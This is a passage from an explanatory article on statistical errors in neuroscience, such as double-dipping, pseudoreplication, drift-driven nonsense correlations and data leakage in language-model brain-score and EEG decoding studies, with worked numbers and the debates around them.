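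Another remedy is to choose the analysis in advance. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the lab collects any data, and Ellis considers this the most practical immediate reform. The lab gives up some freedom to react to surprises, although it can still report unplanned analyses as exploratory. A plan helps only if the lab follows it. According to an analysis described on The Transmitter's *Publishing* pages, only 15 of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers kept to their plans completely.

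### Choosing neurons and measuring them in the same data

If 1,000 neurons fire at random during 50 left turns and 50 right turns, about 50 of them will differ significantly between left and right by chance. A lab might call these neurons "turn-selective" and use the same 100 turns to compare their firing on their preferred turn with their firing on the other. The average gap would be a Cohen's d of about 0.47, which many researchers would call a medium-sized effect, but the average gap in 100 new turns would be zero.

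Circular analysis, or double-dipping, uses the same data to choose what to analyse and to measure the effect. Each neuron's measured preference is its true preference plus noise. A lab that picks the neurons with the largest measured preferences favours those whose noise happened to raise the measurement. If it then measures the effect in the same runs, it counts that noise as part of the effect, which can produce a preference where none exists or exaggerate a real one. Brain imagers can make the same mistake by selecting voxels that correlate with a personality score and then reporting the correlation in those voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), who did much to publicise the problem, found at least one circular analysis in 42 percent of 134 functional MRI articles published in five leading journals in 2008.

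Sorting data can also create a false pattern in a plot. If a lab sorts noisy neurons by when each fires most and plots them in that order, the peaks form a diagonal, as if the neurons fired in sequence. The lab can avoid this by using odd-numbered runs to choose the order and then plotting the even-numbered runs in that order.

The general remedy is to select in one part of the data and measure in another. Each part is smaller and noisier than the whole, but the lab can recover some precision by swapping the two parts and averaging the results. Splitting works only if the parts do not share noise. They may share it if a signal drifts slowly through the whole session.

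### Five mice are not 500 samples

Suppose a lab gives a drug to five mice, leaves five others untreated, and records 100 neurons from each mouse, for a total of 500 per group. Neurons from the same mouse tend to resemble each other because they share its genes, its age, its state on the day and the quality of its surgery. Treating the 500 neurons in each group as independent samples is called pseudoreplication.

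The intraclass correlation ρ measures the resemblance as the share of all the variation that lies between animals. With m neurons per animal, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent neurons by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 100 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 500 neurons provide about as much information about the average as 46 independent ones. If the drug did nothing, a test that treated all the neurons as independent would still find a significant difference about 55 percent of the time.

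Recording more neurons from the same mice hardly helps. If the correlation between neurons from the same mouse (ρ) is 0.1, five mice cannot provide more information than 5/ρ, or 50, independent neurons, however many the lab records. Twenty mice with only 10 neurons each would provide as much information as about 105 independent neurons.

Pseudoreplication has long been common. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12 percent of papers. Another 36 percent were suspected of it but gave too little information to confirm. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, sampled experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46 percent, and only 22 percent had clearly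 replicated the right unit. A more recent analysis, which Constantinos Eleftheriou and Peter Kind discussed with The Transmitter, found the same mistake in most studies of neurological disorders in mice. These figures count faulty analyses rather than false findings, since a large effect may well survive the right test.

The simplest valid test averages the neurons within each mouse and compares the five averages in one group with the five in the other. It has little power and hides differences between neurons. A multilevel model keeps every neuron and estimates the variation within and between mice separately, but five mice give only a rough estimate of how much mice vary. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers also resist these analyses because their hypothesis is about the cells or the offspring,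 not the animals they treated. The paper offers a method that allows conclusions about either.

What counts as a sample also depends on the conclusion. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a comment on the 2018 survey, points out that treating repeated measurements of one mouse as independent can raise the false positive rate if the aim is to learn about mice in general. The same measurements may be valid samples for a claim about that one mouse.

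### Three objections to one memory study

A 2024 study in *Nature* drew objections on all three grounds. Stephen Quake, Thomas Südhof and their colleagues reported 107 genes whose activity changed with a mouse's memory of a foot shock, in six types of neurons from the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear. *Nature* published a critique by Eran Mukamel and Zhaoxia Yu in June 2025. The Transmitter's *Memory study sparks debate over statistical methods* describes the critique and the reply.

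Quake and colleagues tested 3,350 genes without correcting for the number of tests. Mukamel and Yu calculated that a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 160 false positives by chance, more than the 107 genes reported. They reanalysed the data with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is standard in large genetic studies. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the longest list in which the last p-value, at rank k out of m tests, is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. This aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted results are false. For a list of 107 genes out of 3,350, every p-value would have to be below about 0.0016. None of the 107 genes passed.

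The original analysis had also treated cells from one mouse as independent. When Mukamel and Yu pooled the cells of each type within each mouse, 21 genes passed the uncorrected threshold and none passed the corrected one. They also accused the team of double-dipping, because it had restricted the analysis to genes with "biologically meaningful regulation". In their view, this filled the sample with genes that would appear to change even without true differences.

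Quake and Südhof replied that the correction would have risked "overlooking genuine effects by making the criteria for significance overly stringent". That risk is real, especially with few animals, so although all 107 genes failed the corrected test, some may still matter. A lab looking for leads can reasonably accept some false ones if it then tests the leads another way. The team followed up selected genes by staining slices of brain tissue and found some additional support. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who took no part in either study, said that it would be unfair to dismiss all the results but "reckless" to believe that every gene was involved.

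The reply is a better reason to publish a list of candidate genes than to say that 107 genes changed. A team worried about missed leads could have allowed a false discovery rate of 20 percent and told readers to expect about a fifth of the list to be wrong. The relaxed threshold was also not the authors' usual practice. The computational biologist Lior Pachter pointed out that they had applied the correction in similar studies, including one that appeared in *Nature* shortly afterwards.

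### Signals that drift together

Observations can also depend on each other because they are close in time. As a mouse gets tired and its brain shifts slightly against the probe, firing rates rise or fall over many minutes. If behaviour also changes slowly, it may rise and fall with the firing rates by chance. Statisticians have called this kind of match a "nonsense correlation" since 1926.

Drift reduces the effective sample much as shared animals do. Suppose two unrelated signals each have a correlation between neighbouring trials, a for one and b for the other, that fades steadily over longer gaps. For the purpose of correlating them, n trials are worth roughly

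n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent trials. If a and b are both 0.9, then 200 trials are worth about 21.

In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) took public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice and compared each neuron's firing rate with the price of Bitcoin at that moment. The correlation was significant for 70.5 percent of the neurons, but for only 4.9 percent when random numbers replaced the price. After a Bonferroni correction, 34.7 percent of the neurons still correlated significantly with the price, because correcting for many tests does not fix individual p-values that are already wrong. Using shuffled prices as the comparison left 41.5 percent significant, because shuffling destroys the slow trend that produced the false correlations.

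*Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, an essay in The Transmitter, gives an example from some experiments in which a stimulus appears mostly on the left for about 100 trials, then mostly on the right. If the probe loses contact with a neuron after the first block, that neuron will seem to fire only when the stimulus is usually on the left.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) tested ten possible remedies on simulated neurons whose activity drifted independently of behaviour. Ordinary regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Most of the alternatives compare the real correlation with correlations from data altered in various ways that should leave no genuine relationship.

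| Method | What the analyst compares with the real data | What it needs | Harris's result for unrelated signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudosession | New stimulus sequences drawn by the experiment's own random rule | A variable that the experimenter randomised | Expected rate of false positives |
| Session permutation | Behaviour from other sessions | At least five sessions under the same conditions | Expected rate |
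| Linear shift | One signal moved earlier or later against the middle of the other | One signal with no consistent trend across sessions | Below 3 percent in the conservative version |
| Circular shift | One signal moved in time, with its end wrapped round to its start | A start and end that match | Too many false positives |
| Phase randomisation | A signal with the same frequencies but scrambled timing | A signal that joins up smoothly when wrapped round | Too many false positives |

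Cross-validation, which tests a model's predictions on trials it was not fitted to, did not solve the problem either, because the same drift can affect both sets of trials. The safest remedy is for the lab to randomise whatever it can when it designs the experiment. It can't randomise a mouse's choices or running speed, so for those it needs repeated sessions. Even then, a correlation may have a common cause, for example if recordings and performance both deteriorate from day to day.

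Both methods that Harris found most reliable are now in use. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) used pseudosessions, and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) used session permutation. Other studies still use circular shifts. In *INTENSE* (2026), Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues apply them to calcium imaging, which records neurons through a fluorescent signal that fades slowly and adds its own drift. But they ran their whole procedure on recordings in which they had destroyed the alignment between brain activity and behaviour, and estimated that only 2 to 3 percent of their accepted results were false. A check like this on a lab's own data is more informative than a method's general record, provided the altered data keep the drift.

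### Do neurons in the striatum encode the value of actions?

The most consequential argument about drift concerns the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that helps animals learn from reward. According to a popular theory, the brain keeps an estimate Q of the reward to expect from each action. After an action brings a reward R, its estimate moves a little towards it:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The learning rate α is usually small, so Q changes slowly over many trials. Researchers fit this model to an animal's choices and then look for neurons whose firing correlates significantly with the value of exactly one of two actions. Several prominent studies had reported that 10 to 40 percent of striatal neurons meet this criterion.

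In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard analysis for identifying action-value neurons to simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. The analysis used two tests at the 5 percent level, so it should have misclassified just under 10 percent of them, but it labelled 42 percent as action-value neurons. It also labelled 42 percent of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a researcher could not distinguish the two cases by the count alone.

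Real neurons with no connection to the task also passed the test. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from a simulated experiment. The analysis classified 36 percent of the monkey neurons and 23 percent of the rat neurons as encoding action values. Longer experiments would not have helped, because the test becomes easier to pass as the number of trials it treats as independent grows.

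They then used session permutation on earlier recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. A neuron now counted as an action-value neuron only if its activity correlated better with the action values from its own session than with those from other sessions. The share of action-value neurons fell from 32 percent to 3.6 percent. The stricter test also missed more real cases, detecting only 29 percent of simulated action-value neurons, but that loss of sensitivity is too small to explain such a steep fall.

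The main reply came from Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), who had reported action-value signals themselves. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, they reanalysed their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain with several stricter tests. With most tests, they found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. With session permutation, they found fewer, but still a significant number in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

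Shin and colleagues argued that session permutation may be too strict for experiments like theirs. The better side switched at the start of each block, and blocks always lasted about 40 trials, so action values in one session resembled those in another. A real action-value neuron would therefore correlate with action values from other sessions too. They preferred phase randomisation because, although it produced too many false positives in Harris's simulations, its false positive rate was only about 5 percent on simulated neurons matched to their own recordings.

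That check was easier than it sounds. The underlying rate in the simulated neurons kept 80 percent of its deviation from one trial to the next, so only about a tenth would remain after ten trials and almost nothing after a whole block. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were concerned about drift over tens of trials, and these neurons had hardly any. The session permutation results are therefore the better evidence in the reply, even though they are less impressive.

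Newer data have made drift a less likely explanation. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded from the striatum of eight mice that turned a wheel to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons (*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*). They compared each neuron with altered data that preserved the slow correlations, and found that 20.2 percent of neurons encoded action values. The share ranged from 13.6 percent in the nucleus accumbens to 27.3 percent in the middle part of the main body of the striatum. The low share in the nucleus accumbens may help explain why the earlier reanalysis, which included that region, found so little.

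Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also raised an objection that does not depend on drift. An animal could learn which action to prefer without estimating the value of either. Its neurons might then encode only this preference, known as the policy. When the two researchers simulated policy neurons, the standard analysis classified 38 percent as action-value neurons. A policy neuron correlates with both action values, in opposite directions, but in noisy data often only one correlation is significant. The analysis then treats the other correlation as absent and classifies the neuron as an action-value neuron.

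Shin and colleagues found neurons that mix value and policy signals in many different ways, so it is unlikely that all of them encode policy alone. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues could not settle the question, because models that learn values fitted their mice's choices as well as models that learn a policy did. There is now good evidence that many striatal neurons carry a signal related to learned reward, but weaker evidence that this signal is the value of an individual action.

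### Why small studies exaggerate real effects

Even when an effect is real, a small study reaches significance mainly when it overestimates the effect, as with the decoder that had only 25 test runs. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average published effect will be too large, a bias known as the winner's curse. With 80 percent power, significant estimates are on average about 13 percent too large. With 20 percent power, they are on average more than twice the true size, even if every lab analyses its data perfectly.

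In *Power failure* (2013), Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies from 49 meta-analyses, which combine results on the same question. The median was 21 percent, and the article became the standard reference for the claim that neuroscience is underpowered. But Nord and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same studies and found that power varied enormously, from very low in some groups of studies to high in others. Both analyses cover studies published by 2013, so neither describes neuroscience today.

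The best-known later argument concerns studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in their behaviour, such as test scores or symptoms of mental illness. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used scans from about 50,000 people and found that most of these correlations were tiny. The largest that replicated was about 0.16. A typical study had about 25 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. Such a study could therefore detect a true correlation of 0.16 only by reporting it as at least two and a half times its true size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual significance threshold, a study would need about 300 people if the true correlation were 0.16 and about 2,200 if it were 0.06. Correcting for tests on many brain regions would raise both numbers.

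This result concerns differences between people. An experiment that compares two conditions within the same person or animal can find large effects with few subjects. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that models combining many brain features could give replicable results with hundreds of participants, at least for some traits. Better measurement of each person can also partly make up for a smaller sample. The Transmitter reports that about 30 minutes of functional MRI per person seems to be the most cost-effective amount for linking brain connectivity to traits.

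In an essay listed on The Transmitter's *Reproducibility* page, opponents of a general rule on sample size argue that requiring hundreds or thousands of participants in every study linking brain features to behaviour would stifle innovation, because researchers need small studies to test new ways of scanning. A small study can show that a method works and is worth repeating, but it gives a poor estimate of how strongly a brain feature predicts behaviour, particularly if the researchers chose that feature because its correlation was significant.

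Repeating a study with a larger sample and publishing the result regardless gives an estimate free of the winner's curse. Effects shrank by about half in the Open Science Collaboration's psychology replications, and Ellis found a similar drop typical across six such projects, which also covered economics, social science and cancer biology. Neuroscience had no completed project of that scale when Ellis wrote in 2022, so brain studies had no comparable correction factor.

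## How can machine-learning methods overstate what a model says about the brain?

A lab can guard against some of the errors that affect significance tests by testing its model on brain recordings it did not use for fitting. This safeguard fails when the test data are not really new, and even when they are, a good score can have a trivial cause.

### How labs compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. For a language model, a lab usually computes it as follows:

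1. People read or hear sentences while a scanner records their brain activity.
2. The lab feeds the same sentences to the model and saves the activity of its artificial neurons, one layer at a time.
3. Using most of the sentences, the lab fits a regression that predicts each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the model's activity.
4. It applies the same weights to the remaining sentences and correlates the predictions with the measured activity.
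5. It averages the correlations over voxels and often divides by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

Labs estimate the ceiling from how well recordings agree across repetitions or across people. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used a ceiling of 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 would become a brain score of 0.5. Because raw correlations are divided by the ceiling, a lab that sets it too low inflates every score.

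In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored highest. On one dataset it accounted for 100 percent of the variance not due to noise. GPT2-XL learned by predicting the next word of a text, so the result suggested that the brain might also be optimising for next-word prediction. Untrained models, whose internal numbers were still random, also scored surprisingly well. Some researchers took this as a sign that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is itself brain-like.

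### A test set that is nearly known in advance

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model before the test. A common cause is a shuffled split, in which a lab randomly assigns individual moments of a recording to the training or test data.

Suppose people read short four-sentence passages, and a voxel's readings are 7, 8 and 7 for three sentences of one passage and 2, 1 and 2 for three sentences of another. The missing reading in the first passage is probably about 7, regardless of what the remaining sentence means. Blood flow, attention and the scanner all change slowly, so neighbouring readings tend to be similar.

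If half of a voxel's variance is shared within a passage and the rest is independent noise, someone could predict each test sentence from the average of the other three. The expected correlation would be

r = 0.5 / √(0.5 + 0.5/3) ≈ 0.61

without using a single word of the text. If the lab instead held out whole passages, this method would have nothing to go on, and the expected correlation would be zero.

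A language model's activity can work in the same way. It is similar for sentences from the same passage, which share a topic and often some of the preceding text, and it differs between passages. The regression can therefore use the activity as a label for the passage.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested this on the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They built a set of features, called OASM, that contains no information about language. Its values are similar for neighbouring moments within a passage and unrelated between passages.

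They focused on functional MRI recordings from two reading experiments, one with 384 sentences and nine participants and the other with 243 sentences and six participants. With shuffled splits, as in the original study, OASM predicted the brain's language areas better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 63 percent in the smaller one.

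Shuffling raised scores and also distorted comparisons. Feghhi and colleagues ranked GPT2-XL's layers by how well they predicted brain activity, and the ranking almost reversed when they kept passages whole. The layers' scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A lab that used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would probably have picked one of those that predicted worst when passages were kept whole.

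The size of the problem differed between datasets. In data from five patients who read isolated sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain, OASM did 92 percent as well as GPT2-XL. In data from five people who listened to stories, OASM explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL when the splits were shuffled. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

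Hadidi, Feghhi and Song extended the work to more models and recordings in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They concluded that shuffled splits had contributed to influential but spurious findings, but that many studies in the field avoid the problem. In *Open reviews* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version accepted the point about shuffling but said the error was in "a particular thread of papers".

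Holding out whole stretches of a recording is easy. *LITcoder* (2025) introduces software for such studies that can split recordings into continuous blocks and optionally drop the moments next to each boundary, since even those can leak information between the training and test data. Some recent work follows this practice. For example, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (October 2026), a study of people listening to stories, describes training on nine stories and testing on a separate one.

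### Sentence length, position and single words

A clean split shows that a model predicts the brain, but not why. Feghhi and colleagues therefore kept passages whole and compared GPT2-XL with much simpler features. They measured performance as

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

which is the share of the variance that the model explains in new data.

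| Features | Variance explained, 384 sentences | Variance explained, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| The same, plus a fixed meaning for each word | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| The same, plus word senses and syntax | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| The same, plus GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% |

Sentence length and position fully explained the untrained model's success. Adding untrained GPT2-XL to those two features made the predictions slightly worse on average. An untrained network's activity can reflect both features by accident. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activity over the words of each sentence, so longer sentences tended to give larger sums. GPT2 also adds a set of numbers to each word based on its position in the text. Even when those numbers are random, sentences at the same position get similar ones. The untrained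 scores are therefore no evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

Length, position and fixed word meanings accounted for 81 percent of the variance that the trained GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 90 percent in the smaller one. The match is still real, since language areas presumably respond to the meanings of words. But these features leave little of the match to be explained by how GPT2-XL processes words in context, and the claim about next-word prediction depends on that processing. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where the gap between simple features and language models may be much larger.

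### Training a model to match a scrambled brain

Some researchers train models to increase the match as well as measuring it. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (October 2026), Rahbar tested how much, if any, of the resulting score depends on the brain.

Rahbar measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems arrange the same sentences relative to one another and equals 1 if the arrangements are identical. Training a small language model to match functional MRI responses to 627 sentences raised its CKA from 0.095 to 0.337, against a ceiling of about 0.54. Rahbar then repeated the training with the brain responses shuffled so that each sentence had the wrong one, and again with random noise in place of the responses. CKA still reached 0.31 both times.

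Only about 0.03 of the final score therefore depended on matching each sentence with its own brain response. In two larger models, this part was 0.06 to 0.07. The effect was small but consistent across repeated training runs, so the models had picked up something specific to the brain. But Rahbar found no detectable improvement in the models' grammar.

CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. Before comparing anything with a model, Rahbar had reduced the brain responses to their 128 main dimensions, and a shuffled copy of those responses had a CKA of 0.204 with the originals. In this setting, the value for unrelated targets closely followed

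CKA ≈ k/n

where k is the number of dimensions and n the number of sentences, here 128/627. Keeping 256 dimensions would double it to 0.41. A lab can work this out before training a model, although Rahbar warns against simply subtracting it from a model's score. The original model's 0.095 was already lower.

Rahbar scored the models on the same sentences used to train them, and did so with CKA rather than a regression tested on new sentences. In a regression with a clean split between training and test data, shuffled brain responses should score about zero. The result therefore does not mean that nine-tenths of every published brain score is spurious.

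Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, drew a broader negative conclusion, attributing the apparent matches in one set of results to factors covered by the controls. But Jia's criteria were strict, and a model that fails them can still share some information with the brain.

### Evidence that part of the match is real

One possible objection to brain scores is that any large network gives a regression so many numbers that some will predict brain activity. Parra tested this with three models trained to fill gaps in protein sequences. They resembled common language models in design and training task but had never been trained on human language. They scored at most 0.03 on the 243 sentences, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23.

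That is good evidence against the objection, but it does not show which property of language matters. A protein model has learned nothing about words, so comparing text models with it cannot separate the effects of word meaning from those of grammar or context. The comparison may also be a poor test of sentence length, because Parra took these models' activity from a single summary position instead of summing over the words. Parra also does not say whether sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, leakage may have raised the text models' scores.

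In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to isolate the contribution of context. They used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* in four runs, and always tested on a held-out run.

They first scrambled the order of the words in each stretch of 20 words that they gave to GPT-2. The words stayed the same, so any fall in the match must have come from something other than the individual words. But scrambling also makes the next word harder to predict. To deal with this, they trained a second version of the model on other parts of the chapter, and stopped when scrambling hurt its next-word prediction about as much as it hurt the original's. They then compared the two falls in brain alignment A:

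(A_tuned − A_tuned, scrambled) − (A_original − A_original, scrambled)

If word-level information and next-word prediction were the whole explanation, this difference should be about zero. It was positive in two areas associated with language, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. The argument assumes that brain alignment rises linearly with prediction performance, which was only roughly true in their data (correlation 0.61). The effect was also smaller in larger models, perhaps because the chapter was too short to train them much.

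Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly while staying equally good at modelling text. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way on brain images in the wrong order. Across more than 200 language tasks, the models trained to predict the brain badly did worse on average, although the results were weaker and less consistent for GPT-2. This suggests that the model activity that predicts the brain also carries linguistic information. The experiment does not show that brains and models process language alike, because destroying information about word meanings in some other way might do similar harm.

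Together, these studies make it likely that language models and brains share some information about language, including a little about context. They give much less support to the idea that a model with a higher brain score works more like a brain.

### Decoding pictures from watermelons

Leakage can be even more damaging in decoding. In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a program could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. The program used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Other groups later used the same data to generate pictures from brain activity.

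Each of the six participants saw images in blocks of 50 of the same kind, with each image shown for half a second and a blank screen between blocks. The researchers put some images from every block into the training data and others into the test data. EEG signals drift, so a program could succeed by recognising the block without detecting anything about the objects.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, ran the published code on the published data and got 93.7 percent, so the result was reproducible. They then ran several checks:

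- The program still reached about 93 percent from a single instant of each recording, so it did not need to follow the brain's response to an image over time.
- Removing slow signals reduced its accuracy to about 32 percent. The original article had described such a filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues that this was a misprint and that they had not used it.
- When Li and colleagues trained the program on five people and tested it on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance.
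- They recorded another person looking at the same images in mixed order, and no program could identify the objects.
- They then gave every image in a mixed block the same meaningless label. Without the filter, programs could identify these labels almost perfectly.

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that slow drift had inflated the original figure, but they still got about 50 percent after filtering. They also tried to classify the blank periods by the neighbouring block, which should work if drift is strong, and did only slightly better than chance. They argued that Li and colleagues had created much of the problem themselves by recording for more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, which would make a participant inattentive. The original sessions lasted about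 four minutes. They also objected to the critique's title, which they considered a malicious accusation.

Some of these points are reasonable. Brains differ, so a program could fail on a sixth person even if it had learned something real about the other five. But the new figure of 50 percent still comes from training and test images in the same blocks. Testing on whole blocks left out of training would have settled the matter, but the original data do not allow it because each participant saw each kind of object in only one block. When Palazzo and colleagues did their own test with mixed images, they could not identify the objects either. They attributed this to weaker brain responses in that design. That is possible, but no recording that excludes the confound supports the original claim.

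In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons to test decoding without a brain. They recorded each watermelon for over an hour and divided the recordings into 40 blocks to imitate a picture-viewing study. A simple program identified the "picture category" with 88.8 percent accuracy. They also imitated studies of emotion and of attention to sounds, in which several blocks share a label, so they could hold out whole blocks. When they did, accuracy fell to chance. The results show that drift alone can produce a score as high as the original one, but not how much of the original score came from drift.

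A program's accuracy can be inflated even when the images are shown in mixed order. Some labs show each person the same images many times to get more training data. If one showing of an image is in the training data and another is in the test data, the program can recognise that image without learning anything about its category. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, identified 16 publications with this problem and estimated that it had inflated their accuracies by 4.5 to 7.4 percent.

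### How much does each kind of leak matter?

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) introduced leaks on purpose and measured the effect. They predicted people's age, attention problems and reasoning test scores from functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. The table shows their correlations between predicted and actual values for a dataset of several hundred young people.

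| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing brain connections using everyone's data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20 percent of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusting for other variables using everyone's data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

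The largest effect came from choosing the 5 percent of connections most related to the trait before setting the test participants aside, which is a form of double-dipping. This made a useless predictor of attention problems look moderately good, with a correlation of 0.48.

Leaks did the most harm where there was little real signal. Using all the data to choose connections mattered least in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 people. Some leaks made almost no difference, and one made the predictions worse. A leak in an article is therefore a good reason to ask for a new analysis, but it does not prove that the result is false.

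Leakage is common enough to worry about. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review in which 10 of 57 brain-imaging prediction studies may have leaked information by simplifying the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. A broader review found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields.

The best protection is a test set that the modellers never see. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind competition to identify autism from brain scans. The best entries reached an area under the curve of about 0.80, meaning that they would rank a random autistic person above a random non-autistic person about 80 percent of the time. The figure fell to 0.72 on scans from a new site. Some published studies that add questionnaire answers to the scans report accuracies of 95 to 100 percent. Accuracy and area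 under the curve are not directly comparable, but the questionnaire answers may reveal much of the diagnosis, in which case the scans contribute little to the reported accuracy.

### Tuning, lucky seeds and weak baselines

A lab can also leak information by trying many settings and reporting the one with the best test score, because it has then used the test data for tuning. Suppose the rats' hippocampus contains no information about the coming turn, and the lab tries 20 unrelated decoders on the same 100 test runs. The best one will get about 59 right on average, close to the 60 that the lab reported. To avoid this, labs can choose settings on a third set of data, called validation data, and use the test data only once.

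Choosing a model's best layer by its test score also inflates that score. Feghhi and colleagues chose the trained GPT2-XL's layer this way, but the choice favoured the language model over the simple features, so it worked against their own argument.

A lab can also choose which training run to report, because a neural network's training usually starts from random numbers and scores vary between runs. If the scores of repeated runs average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten will be about 0.33. A lab that compares its own best run with a single run of a rival model can seem to have made progress when the two models are equally good. The choice of run matters just as much when a lab claims that a network develops a brain-like feature, as with networks trained to navigate.

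Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis*, compared common machine-learning practices with questionable research practices in psychology. Trying several ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising can be a form of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and an unreported search through settings resembles p-hacking. They recommended stating the range of settings in advance and reporting results for all reasonable choices, not just the best. They acknowledged that much machine-learning research is exploratory and hard to plan.

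A weak baseline can make an ordinary score look impressive. This is a particular risk in brain-to-text research, where a program turns brain recordings into sentences with help from a language model. The language model can write plausible sentences without any brain data, and some of its words will be right. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes two controls for this. One runs the same language model with the same instructions but no brain signal, and the other replaces the signal with noise. Only the improvement over these controls is evidence that the program is using information from the brain recordings.

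### When the dataset itself is unsound

No way of splitting a dataset into training and test sets can correct unreliable labels, because the test labels are as unreliable as the training labels. In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and combined them with photographs of other children. He posted the collection of more than 2,900 images, half labelled autistic and half not, on Kaggle, a public site for machine-learning data. Researchers then trained neural networks to tell the two groups apart.

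Nobody could check the labels because the children's identities were unknown. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, the publisher concluded that the dataset was unreliable and that its creator had collected the images without ethical approval or consent. It decided to retract 38 articles, conference papers and book chapters, and remove the text of all but one. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop called the way the dataset was assembled "absolute bonkers". The pictures also varied in lighting, angle and expression, and if those differed between the source websites, a network could have scored well by learning to tell the websites apart.

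At least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset, so the error spread well beyond one publisher. *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers later added expressions of concern to 25 articles, and that several papers from other publishers remained available without a retraction.

### A control for each fault

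Most of these faults leave a high score that looks like any other, but each has a control that can expose it.

| Fault | Control | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring moments in training and test data | Hold out whole passages, stories or blocks | The score collapses |
| Repeated images or people | Keep every copy on the same side of the split | The score falls |
| Selecting features on all the data | Shuffle the labels and rerun everything, including the selection | Meaningless labels score above chance |
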